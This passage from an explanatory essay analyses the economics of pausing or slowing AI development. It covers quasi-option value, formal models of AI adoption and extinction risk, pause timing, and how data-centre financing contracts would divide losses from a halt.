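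MacAskill thinks the same process could also help bring about "viatopia", his word for a society on course for a near-best outcome. He suggests that a short period of reflection could lead to a longer one. For example, the country leading in AI might pause frontier development for a month, then extend the pause if its leaders needed more time. One commenter objected that people who fear a long pause would then have a reason to oppose a short one. Another pointed out that people who deliberate may change their minds, whereas the rulers in MacAskill's example keep wanting power. That gives less reason to expect each pause to lead to a longer one.

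### Locked in or merely popular

An AI strategy can be popular because it is the best one available or because its users are locked in. It can have many users and high revenue in either case, so better evidence comes from how people respond when they have a reason to leave.

One way to measure lock-in is to see how customers respond to price. If a modest subsidy moves many of them to an alternative, they were not locked in. Another is to look at new customers, who have no old system to replace. If hospitals buying their first AI system usually choose a different one from those other hospitals already use, switching costs are probably keeping existing customers from changing. If they choose the same system, it may be better, or it may just have a larger network.

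How hard a path is to leave can differ between a single company and the whole industry. For example, Anthropic's rapid growth since 2025 would have been difficult if business customers had been locked in to older suppliers. But customers who can easily change supplier may still depend on frontier models in general. Pierson, following the economic historian Douglass North, expects path dependence to be strongest where many organisations and rules support one another.

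The strongest evidence of lock-in would be a failure to change course after a strategy had reached its tipping point. Suppose evaluators find that developers have exceeded a government's limit on acceptable risk, and an affordable alternative is available. If the government and the developers still kept to the strategy, its popularity would be a poor explanation. If they switched and the alternative brought the risk back below the limit, the strategy was not locked in.

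## The value of waiting when a choice cannot be undone

The toy calculation for AI left out the value of keeping a choice open until the government knows more. Economists worked out how to count this value for decisions about wild land in the 1970s. A government that develops a valley can't restore it, but if it leaves the valley alone, it can still develop it later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased towards development in such cases, and the economist Claude Henry reached the same result that year. The bias arises because the analysis replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages and ignores what the government may learn before its next decision.

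### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, related it to the value of information. In his definition, it is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. If $X$ is the uncertain later payoff from acting, and not acting pays nothing, then

$$QOV = E[\max(0, X)] - \max(0, E[X])$$

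where $E$ is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. People who will learn the facts can pick the better option in each outcome. People who won't learn them have to choose once, on the basis of the average. The difference can't be negative, because anyone who receives information can ignore it.

### An irreversible release

Suppose a developer can release a product, such as the weights of an AI model, now or in the next period, and can't withdraw it afterwards. Releasing it now earns 4 units in the first period. In the second period, there is a 0.7 probability that the product turns out to be safe and earns 10 units, and a 0.3 probability that it turns out to be harmful and loses 15. If the developer waits, it gives up the 4 units but can still release the product in the second period.

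| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | | 0 |
| Release now | 4 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 | 6.5 |
| Wait without learning, then release | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 | 2.5 |
| Wait and learn, then release only if safe | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |

An analyst who compared releasing now with never releasing would choose to release. An analyst who also considered postponing, but assumed the developer would learn nothing in the meantime, would make the same choice, because releasing now is worth 6.5 and waiting is worth 2.5. But if the developer will know by the second period whether the product is safe, waiting is worth 7 and becomes the better choice. The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, which is 7 − 2.5 = 4.5.

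Waiting is better by half a unit, because the developer gives up 4 units to avoid an expected loss of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. The benefits of a safe product don't affect this difference, whether they are 10 units or 100, because the developer gets them either way. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) derives the same rule for land. The owner should wait if the immediate benefit of development is smaller than the expected loss in the bad case.

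A positive quasi-option value is not enough reason to wait. If the immediate benefit were 5 units instead of 4, releasing now would be worth 7.5 and would be the better choice, although the quasi-option value would still be 4.5. This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher's argument. Fisher and Hanemann point out that Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual.

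*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives the full rule, under which acting now is right only if its net benefit exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without learning anything. In the example, that sum is 4.5 + 2.5 = 7, which exceeds the net benefit of 6.5, so waiting is better.

### Real options

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and the holder can let it lapse if the share price falls. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat a firm's opportunity to invest like a call option, an approach known as real options.

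Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a factory that makes one item a year forever. The factory costs 100 units to build. The item sells for 10 this year, and from next year it will sell for either 15 or 5, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, building now brings in 110 units on average, for a profit of 10. If the firm waits a year, it can build only if the price has risen, for a profit of 65. There is a 50% chance of that, so waiting has an expected profit of 29.5 after discounting by a year, and the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable.

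Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the gain from being able to wait, compared with the best now-or-never choice. For the factory, it is 29.5 − 10 = 19.5. Fisher argued that this is the same quantity as quasi-option value, but Traeger, extending a correction other economists published in 2005, shows that the two generally differ. In the release example, quasi-option value is 4.5 and Dixit and Pindyck's value is 7 − 6.5 = 0.5. The developer should use the smaller figure to set a budget. If learning the facts requires research, it should pay at most half a unit for it, because at any higher price it would do better to release now.

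### When waiting also causes lasting losses

So far, the developer has lost only the first period's earnings by waiting. Suppose the developer also permanently loses a tenth of the later benefit, perhaps because some customers have settled on a competitor's product. A safe product then yields 9 units instead of 10, waiting with learning is worth 6.3, and releasing now is the better choice. The quasi-option value is still 4.5, because the loss lowers the value of waiting by the same amount with and without learning.

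If $L$ is the share of the later benefit that the developer loses by waiting, it should wait only if

$$4.5 > 4 + 7L$$

so a loss of just over 7% is enough to reverse the decision. The size of the benefit now matters too. If a safe product yielded 100 units, the developer should release it immediately if waiting cost more than about 0.7% of that benefit.

Under two-sided irreversibility, both acting now and waiting cause losses that nobody can recover. Economists have studied this mostly in climate policy. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) notes that a power company can't recover what it spends on equipment to clean its emissions, which is a reason to wait until the need is clear. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, so cutting emissions now prevents damage that no later policy could undo. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits both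 effects, the first of which favours waiting and the second acting early. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examines the same tension between emitting too much and investing too early in pollution control. Pindyck summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which faster learning justifies lower initial emissions if the policy has no sunk costs, but can justify either lower or higher ones if some costs are sunk.

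Pindyck also uses real options to work out when a government should adopt a costly and permanent cut in emissions. With no uncertainty, it should act once the damage it would prevent is worth as much as the cut costs. If the social cost of pollution fluctuates unpredictably, it should wait until that cost is higher by a factor of

$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma - 1}, \quad \text{where} \quad \gamma = \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

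if the cost has no upward or downward trend. Here $r$ is the discount rate and $\sigma$ is the annual volatility of the social cost. At a discount rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the factor is 2. At a volatility of 40%, it is about 3.7.

The same mathematics can therefore support delaying the release of a technology or delaying its regulation. People who cite the value of waiting in a dispute over AI have to show which losses on each side would last and how large they are.

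### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

In the release example, the developer learned the facts by the second period whatever it did, which economists call passive learning. In active learning, the information comes only from acting. If the developer can find out whether the product is safe only by releasing it, waiting is worth 2.5 instead of 7, and releasing now is again the better choice. The developer can't use what it learns here, because it can't withdraw the product, but waiting no longer has any benefit to offset the 4 units lost by delaying.

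Fisher and Hanemann use oil off the California coast as an example of active learning, since a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is. They think most uncertainty about environmental damage is different. For example, biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down.

Even then, the information depends on someone doing the research. Waiting is worth 2.5 units plus 4.5 times the chance that the research settles the question by the second period, so that chance has to be above 89% for waiting to beat an immediate release. A pause during which nobody does the relevant safety research would be worth only 2.5 units.

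Active learning strengthens the case for some action, but not necessarily for full-scale action. Suppose a trial with a tenth of the users would reveal whether the product is safe, and would bring a tenth of the first-period earnings and, if the product is harmful, a tenth of the damage. If the developer then released the product fully only if it was safe, the trial would be worth

$$0.4 + 0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 1.5 = 6.95$$

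which is better than a full release and nearly as good as learning the facts without any release. Fisher and Hanemann accordingly stress that the right amount of development depends on how much of it is necessary to produce the information. A company can run such a trial when it controls access to a model, but it can't publish a model's weights to only a tenth of the world.

Climate damage is partly a case of active learning too, because some of it becomes visible only as the planet warms. Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, find that the best carbon price therefore rises faster than the economy until the planet has warmed enough to reveal the long-run damage, and more slowly after that.

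### When expected learning justifies more caution

Many climate policy advisers have concluded from Arrow and Fisher's work that people should generally commit themselves less today if they expect to learn more. This precautionary result compares two situations that differ only in how much information will arrive later. It holds only in some cases.

The clearest case is an all-or-nothing choice that nobody can reverse. For this case, Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a short proof that the prospect of better information can lead people to wait when they would otherwise have acted, but never the reverse. Better information can raise the value of waiting and can't lower it, and it doesn't change the value of acting because people who have already acted can't use it. This is true however much people lose by waiting, provided that the information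 doesn't come from the action itself.

The proof shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Suppose the developer in the example can wait for a test that is right 95% of the time, whether the product is safe or harmful. Waiting is then worth about 6.4 units, so the developer should still release now. The test would have to be right about 96% of the time to change the decision.

Choices of degree are harder. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways, knowing that the paving cannot be undone. The precautionary result holds here, so the more the planner expects to learn, the less land it should pave now. Land left unpaved can still be farmed if the planner learns that farms are more valuable, or paved later if highways are.

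The result can fail when someone decides how much to save before learning what their investments will earn. They have a reason to save more, so that they can invest more if the news is good, but also a reason to save less, because better information will improve their later decisions and leave them less worried about the future. Epstein finds that the outcome depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike risk in proportion to what they have. The prospect of learning more leads people to save more if this measure is below 1 and less if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1.

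*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) finds a similar threshold for a product whose harmful effects accumulate. The prospect of learning justifies using less of the product now only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. For people with constant relative risk aversion $R$ and consumption $c$, absolute risk aversion is $R/c$ and prudence is $(R+1)/c$, so the condition is again $R < 1$. Economists' estimates of $R$ range from 0.1 to 100, so this result gives little general support to precaution.

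In one of their simulations, $R$ is 0.5 and people expect news that will change the chance of high damage from 50% to either 70% or 30%. Expecting this news reduces their current consumption from 10 units to 4. If they also can't remove any of the harmful substance later, consumption falls below 2. When $R$ is 2 and people can remove the substance later, expecting news increases consumption instead. If they can't remove it, that inability reduces consumption while the expected news increases it, and the result depends on how much they expect to learn.

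Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that even the simplest model of global warming fails to meet the conditions under which Epstein's theorem gives an answer. When they added learning to an empirical warming model, they found that for most parameter values the prospect of better information justified cutting emissions less now. Gollier and colleagues suggest that irreversibility may matter less here than it seems to, because it restricts a later government only if that government wants to remove greenhouse gases from the air. They thought a later government was much more likely to want only to cut emissions sharply.

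Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, dispute that the precautionary result is so limited. They argue that several conditions in this literature are sufficient for the result but not necessary, so it may hold even where those conditions fail. The two exceptions they identify are an unusual kind of benefit function and the savings problem, and they think neither is likely to matter much in practice. They attribute the savings exception to people's unwillingness to shift consumption between periods rather than to their dislike of risk.

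Their argument is convincing when a decision-maker simply adds up benefits over time, but their review omits Ulph and Ulph's warming model, in which the result failed for most parameter values. De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, also concludes that only a restricted class of preferences produces the result for every kind of information.

Whether the prospect of learning more favours waiting depends on the AI decision. Publishing a model's weights is nearly all-or-nothing, so it favours waiting if testers can learn what they need without publication. The speed of development is a matter of degree and its effects accumulate, so general theory doesn't settle whether expected learning is a reason to slow down. Answering that requires a model of the specific choice, and economists have built several for the adoption of AI.

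### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these models assume that the decision-maker can assign a probability to each outcome and revise it as evidence arrives. In the release example, the developer knew that the chance of harm was 30%. If it doesn't know the chance, it can calculate the threshold above which waiting is better, as in the toy calculation. Waiting to learn more is better if the chance of harm is above 27%. An analyst who ignored the option to wait would favour release up to 56%, so considering that option changes the decision when the chance is between the two figures.

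Suppose experts agree only that the chance of harm is between 10% and 30%, a range that includes the 27% threshold.

| Choice | Value if the chance of harm is 10% | Value if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Wait and learn | 9 | 7 |

A developer that wants the best result under the least favourable estimate should wait, because waiting then yields 7 units and releasing yields 6.5. If it wants to limit its possible regret, it should release now, because releasing could be worse than waiting by at most 0.5 units, while waiting could be worse than releasing by 2.5. Both rules are reasonable, and the developer can't choose between them by doing more arithmetic.

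The precautionary principle is a response to this kind of uncertainty. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Gollier and colleagues make the principle precise by assuming a single starting probability that people revise as science advances, but this leaves out the case in which experts can't agree on that probability.

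The size of the harm may be just as uncertain. If waiting causes no lasting loss, the developer should wait whenever the probability of harm times its size exceeds the 4 units it gives up. For a loss of 150 units instead of 15, a probability of 2.7% is enough, and few people can say with confidence whether a risk that small is 2% or 4%. The calculation also covers only the harms that someone has listed. Keeping a choice open gives some protection against harms nobody has thought of, but the calculation can't measure that protection.

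## Economic models of how fast to adopt AI

Since 2023, economists and philosophers have built formal models of how fast to develop or adopt AI, with very different results. In one, a well-informed planner would take about forty years to spread AI through the whole economy. In another, superintelligence would raise people's life expectancy even if launching it carried a 90% risk of killing everyone.

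### Adoption one sector at a time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) divide an economy into many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A sector that is already using the new technology when a disaster happens may be unable to switch back to the old one. The planner doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but grows more optimistic with each year that passes without one.

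If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the planner should introduce it in a sector once

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(d-1)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

The left side is this year's gain, which is output with the new technology ($Q_N$) minus output with the old one ($Q_O$). The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, $\lambda$ is the rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector can't go back. Damage is $d$ times the new technology's output, $g_N$ and $g_O$ are the growth rates with the new and old technologies, and $\rho$ is the discount rate.

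In one example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, and a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology then cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

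Faster growth justifies slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. At a 4% discount rate, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount, and damage that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times. The benefits grow too, but a planner who delays loses only the benefits from the years of delay, while a sector that cannot switch back suffers the damage indefinitely. The slowdown does not appear at first. By the formula, the faster-growing technology should enter its first sector after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, because the faster one overtakes the old technology sooner.

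In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth justifies faster rather than slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can also be best if regulation can prevent misuse. The forty-year figure also depends on AI starting out no more productive than what it replaces. If it started out 50% more productive, the same formula would give full adoption after about 29 years.

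Private firms adopt AI too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax slows adoption in every sector but can't change the order. A government can change the order by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk looks low enough.

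### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the planner learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this passive learning "lab learning" and compares it with active learning, or learning by doing, in which wider use is more likely to reveal harm.

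His model has two periods. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 unit per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3 units, with no discounting. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period. The thresholds in his January 2024 draft don't quite match its payoff equations, so these figures come from the equations.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, adoption reversible | Learning by doing, adoption irreversible |
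|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | All | All | All |
| 25% | All | All | 75% |
| 36% | None | All | 44% |
| 45% | None | All | None |

If adoption is reversible, the planner should accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful. At a 36% chance of harm, that loss is 0.08 units and the expected gain in the second period is 0.64. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should hold back a little so that part of the economy can still avoid the damage. A pessimistic planner should try AI in part of the economy, provided the chance of harm isn't too high.

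Lab learning has no effect on early adoption if adoption is reversible, and can only delay it if adoption is irreversible.

Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory and in the world, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well for AI in schools, where the effect depends on how students and teachers respond over several years. He is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument doesn't apply to a harm that would be catastrophic the first time it occurred, because there would be no later decision in which to use the information.

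In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider developers who disagree about the risks. A tax on expected harm can't produce the best outcome, because the regulator can't observe what each developer expects. The paper proposes that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator would then decide whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it.

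### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves out learning altogether. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use it, and should continue as long as

$$v(c) < \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the annual risk, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6. The right side is 10, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, and they should stop when $v$ reaches 10.

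How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Years of use | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, $g/\delta$ is 5, and society should not use AI at all for any of these values of $\gamma$.

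Jones's other model has a single risk, at the moment of adoption, and gives the largest such risk society should accept. It also allows for AI halving mortality, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and halved mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
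| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When $\gamma$ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk because utility has an upper limit. If today's consumption is 1, utility is $7 - 1/c$, so people have 6 units now and could never have more than 7. Rising from 6 to 7 would by itself justify a one-in-seven risk of death, but the acceptable risk is half that because ordinary growth would bring people closer to the limit anyway.

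The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling in the model, so it raises the acceptable risk far more than wealth does. Including longer lives also reverses the effect of caring more about the future. When Jones cuts the discount rate to almost nothing, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at $\gamma = 2$ falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives don't get longer. If they do, it rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all future generations would live longer too.

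*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also concludes that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. Jones's figures suggest that such conclusions depend heavily on whether AI is expected to lengthen lives. His model omits the option of waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he notes that many people would disagree.

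### When to launch superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only the interests of people alive today. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. If people would gain only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

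His next model allows for delay. Safety research steadily reduces the risk, but 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, and the deaths during that year would cancel the gain. A developer facing a 20% risk should wait eight months, and one facing a 50% risk should wait more than nine years. If research halves the risk each year, the developer should wait until the risk is about 3%.

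Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers can study a system capable of artificial general intelligence, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The best pause before launch is 0.3 years if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when one of the assumed phases ends, so the pause lengths are only as reliable as his guesses about when research will slow down.

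He also models developers who run imperfect safety tests and decide after each one whether to launch. Compared with a fixed launch date, testing lengthens the average wait in four of his eight scenarios and shortens it in the other four. The best plan in this version is a rule for responding to evidence, much like the triggers in the Dutch method.

The case for short pauses weakens if medicine advances without superintelligence. If mortality had already fallen to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause at an initial risk of 50% would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years in the same scenario. He doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is.

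The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but notes that those interests could justify even very long delays if the delays reduced the risk of extinction.

### Temporary pauses, with and without rivals

A pause in AI development may delay the final result by much less than the length of the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer whose computing power keeps growing while it waits. Suppose this growth doubles the speed of research every year, and the remaining work would take three years without a pause. A developer that pauses for the first year and then uses all its chips finishes only two months late. If it works for two years before taking the one-year pause, it finishes seven months late.

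Slowing down can also add risk. In the same model, each gain in capability adds risk, and so does each month spent at a dangerous level of capability. A slower developer makes the same gains but spends more months at dangerous levels. If safety research achieves little or nothing in the extra time, the total risk is higher than at full speed.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a rival six months behind the leader. In its model, if rapid AI progress would take 18 months at full speed, the probability of a global catastrophe is 6.7% when both sides keep to a two-year pause and 2.3% when they keep to a three-year one. A leader that pauses alone has only about a year before the rival overtakes it, and the probability is at best 29%. If the rapid progress would take 36 months, the probabilities are 26.1% for the two-year joint pause, 10.3% for the three-year one and at best 49% for the leader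 pausing alone. A joint pause is safer partly because it can last longer, but both sides have to comply.

### Learning from a pilot

For a single company, installing an AI system that soon becomes outdated may be a greater risk than AI being harmful. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. Full deployment has a sunk cost of 2 units and earns money immediately, but the installed system benefits only partly from the next improvement in AI. The pilot costs 0.12 units and earns nothing, but it teaches the firm to use AI better. After piloting or waiting, the firm sees how much AI has improved and deploys it only if that is profitable.

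The quality of AI is 1 at the start. The table shows what each choice is worth for different expectations of its later quality.

| Expected later quality | Share of the improvement captured by a system installed now | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

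If the firm expects a quality of 1.8, it should deploy now only if its system will capture at least 48% of the improvement. If it expects 2.4, the minimum share rises to 73%. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to commit later, even though it makes AI more valuable.

A pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than it adds to the expected value of the later decision. When the expected quality is 1.8, the firm should pay up to 0.22 units for it. The pilot is worth this much only if the skills carry over to later systems, so a demonstration built around one model's quirks may be worth almost nothing. The firm learns how to use AI, not whether AI is harmful, so the result has little bearing on public safety. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI, chose the numbers for illustration.

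### Where the models differ

| Model | What is irreversible | How learning occurs | Who decides | Rivals | Cost of switching course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adoption, in some sectors | Time passes without a disaster | A planner, compared with private firms | No race | None for some sectors, impossible for others |
| Gans | Adoption, in one version | Through use or in a laboratory | A planner | None | None in one version, impossible in the other |
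| Jones | Extinction | No learning | A planner | None | None |
| Bostrom | Launch, and deaths during delay | Safety research and tests | A planner for people alive today | None in the calculations | None |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Catastrophe | Safety work during a pause | A leader and a follower | Yes | Monitoring and a lost lead |
| Tewari | The cost of deployment | Pilots, use and watching AI improve | One firm | Only as a fixed penalty for delay | Included in part |

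Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans about whether people can discover AI's harms without using it widely. Research could settle this factual question for many harms, though the answer probably differs from one to another. How quickly safety research reduces risk is also a factual question, and Bostrom's waiting times depend on it more than on almost anything else.

Whether future generations count and whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths are questions of values. The curvature of utility, meaning how quickly the benefit of extra income falls as people get richer, is partly an empirical question and partly one of values. Economists can measure how much income people give up for safety, but a government still has to decide whether to apply that figure to the survival of humanity.

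Much of the gap between the risks that Bostrom and Jones accept comes from different expectations about medicine rather than different values. Bostrom accepts a risk of up to 97%, while Jones accepts less than a third even with longer lives, unless $\gamma$ is close to 1 or he hardly discounts the future. If Bostrom's simple rule used Jones's lifespans of 100 and 200 years, its limit would fall from 97% to 50%.

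In most of these models, changing course is either free or impossible, so they omit transfer costs. In Jones's simpler model, society can stop using AI in any year without paying for cancelled contracts or idle data centres. Bostrom lets developers start and end a pause for free, although he lists possible side effects that his calculations leave out, such as an overhang or a pause that becomes permanent. Tewari includes the cost of installing a system, but a firm that has deployed one can't replace it.

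In Acemoglu and Lensman's example with 2.6% growth, lowering the chance that a sector gets stuck from 50% to 25% shortens the time to full adoption from about 43 years to 34. They keep this chance constant however long a sector has used AI. If the chance rose with use, a short trial would be safer than their model implies, and long use would be riskier.

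## Money already invested in AI and users who depend on it

A halt to AI development would reduce demand for data centres while their owners still owed money to lenders. If the halt also covered models already in use, people would lose tools they had built their work around.

### The size of the investment

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $41 billion. Chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of this, and buildings and the power supply account for the rest. In his scenario, US developers complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and have more under way. They would invest about $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, or 3.6% of US GDP a year. Railways took about 2.2% a year at their peak and the internet and fibre boom about 1.1%, according to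 Van Nieuwerburgh's figures as reported by 许 in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet have paid for much of the AI construction so far. Their combined capital spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026. That would be the first time it exceeded the cash their businesses bring in, so they need outside funding.

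The $10.3 trillion figure is a scenario, not a forecast. Van Nieuwerburgh's October version gives nearly $9 trillion, or 3.2% of GDP a year. EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026) notes that neither version explains the change. In *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, Greenstein (2026) thinks firms might plausibly build only half as much.

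Most of the money in these two totals is still unspent, so neither total measures the cost of a halt. The five companies' capital spending in 2025 and 2026 is about $1.2 trillion, including spending in other countries and on projects unrelated to AI. If a government halted AI development tomorrow, some existing investments would lose value, but investors would keep the trillions they had not yet committed.

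### How contracts divide the loss

The large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, increasingly rent data centres from outside owners. Those owners borrow from banks, bond investors and private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. Often the borrower is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one project and its debts. If the project fails, lenders can claim its assets but usually not those of the companies behind it, unless one of those companies has guaranteed the debt.

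For example, Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion campus project in Louisiana to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and kept 20%. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet then borrowed about $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion to pay for buildings, power and cooling. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, these would cost about $26 billion for a two-gigawatt campus like Hyperion, and the computing equipment would cost another $56 billion. Outside investors have therefore financed most of the buildings, power and cooling, but the more expensive computing equipment has to be paid for separately.

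Meta will rent the campus for four years from 2029 and can renew four times, up to 2049. At each renewal, it can leave part of the site. The owners then put that part up for sale, and if it sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference. In a March draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh notes that Meta reports neither the future rent nor the guarantee on its balance sheet, although it is certain to pay one or the other.

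If a halt in 2031 made the campus almost useless, Meta would still owe rent until 2033, so its shareholders would bear the loss at first. If Meta then left, it would owe the guarantee. The project's owners would lose money only if the guarantee was too small or Meta couldn't pay it, and the lenders would lose money only after the owners did. But with debt at 90% of the assets' value, a 10% fall in value would wipe out the owners' stake. According to EconoTimes, the project's expected cash flow is 1.12 times its debt payments, so if cash flow fell by about 11% and nothing made up for it, the project couldn't pay in full.

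A legal ban would also raise the question of whether tenants still had to pay rent. Oracle recently told the developer of a data centre in New Mexico that power delays beyond its control should excuse or postpone some of its obligations. 董 reported in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* that, according to people familiar with the loan, Oracle would owe its rent even if the power never arrived. Tenants could make the same argument as Oracle about a government-ordered halt, and the outcome would depend on the wording of each lease.

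OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so they get much of their computing power through hyperscalers, which have good credit. If a halt left a developer unable to pay, its cloud supplier would lose that income but still owe rent on the data centres it leases. The supplier might move its remaining work to buildings it owns and give up leased ones when it could. The loss would then pass to outside investors, many of whom depend on the same few tenants. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, describes this pattern as different deals with the same customer.

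These contracts determine who bears a loss but mostly do not change its size. If a campus loses $5 billion in value, the losses of the tenant, the owners and the lenders should add up to $5 billion. The economy loses more only if defaults have wider effects, for example if banks that lost money on data centres stop lending to sound businesses.

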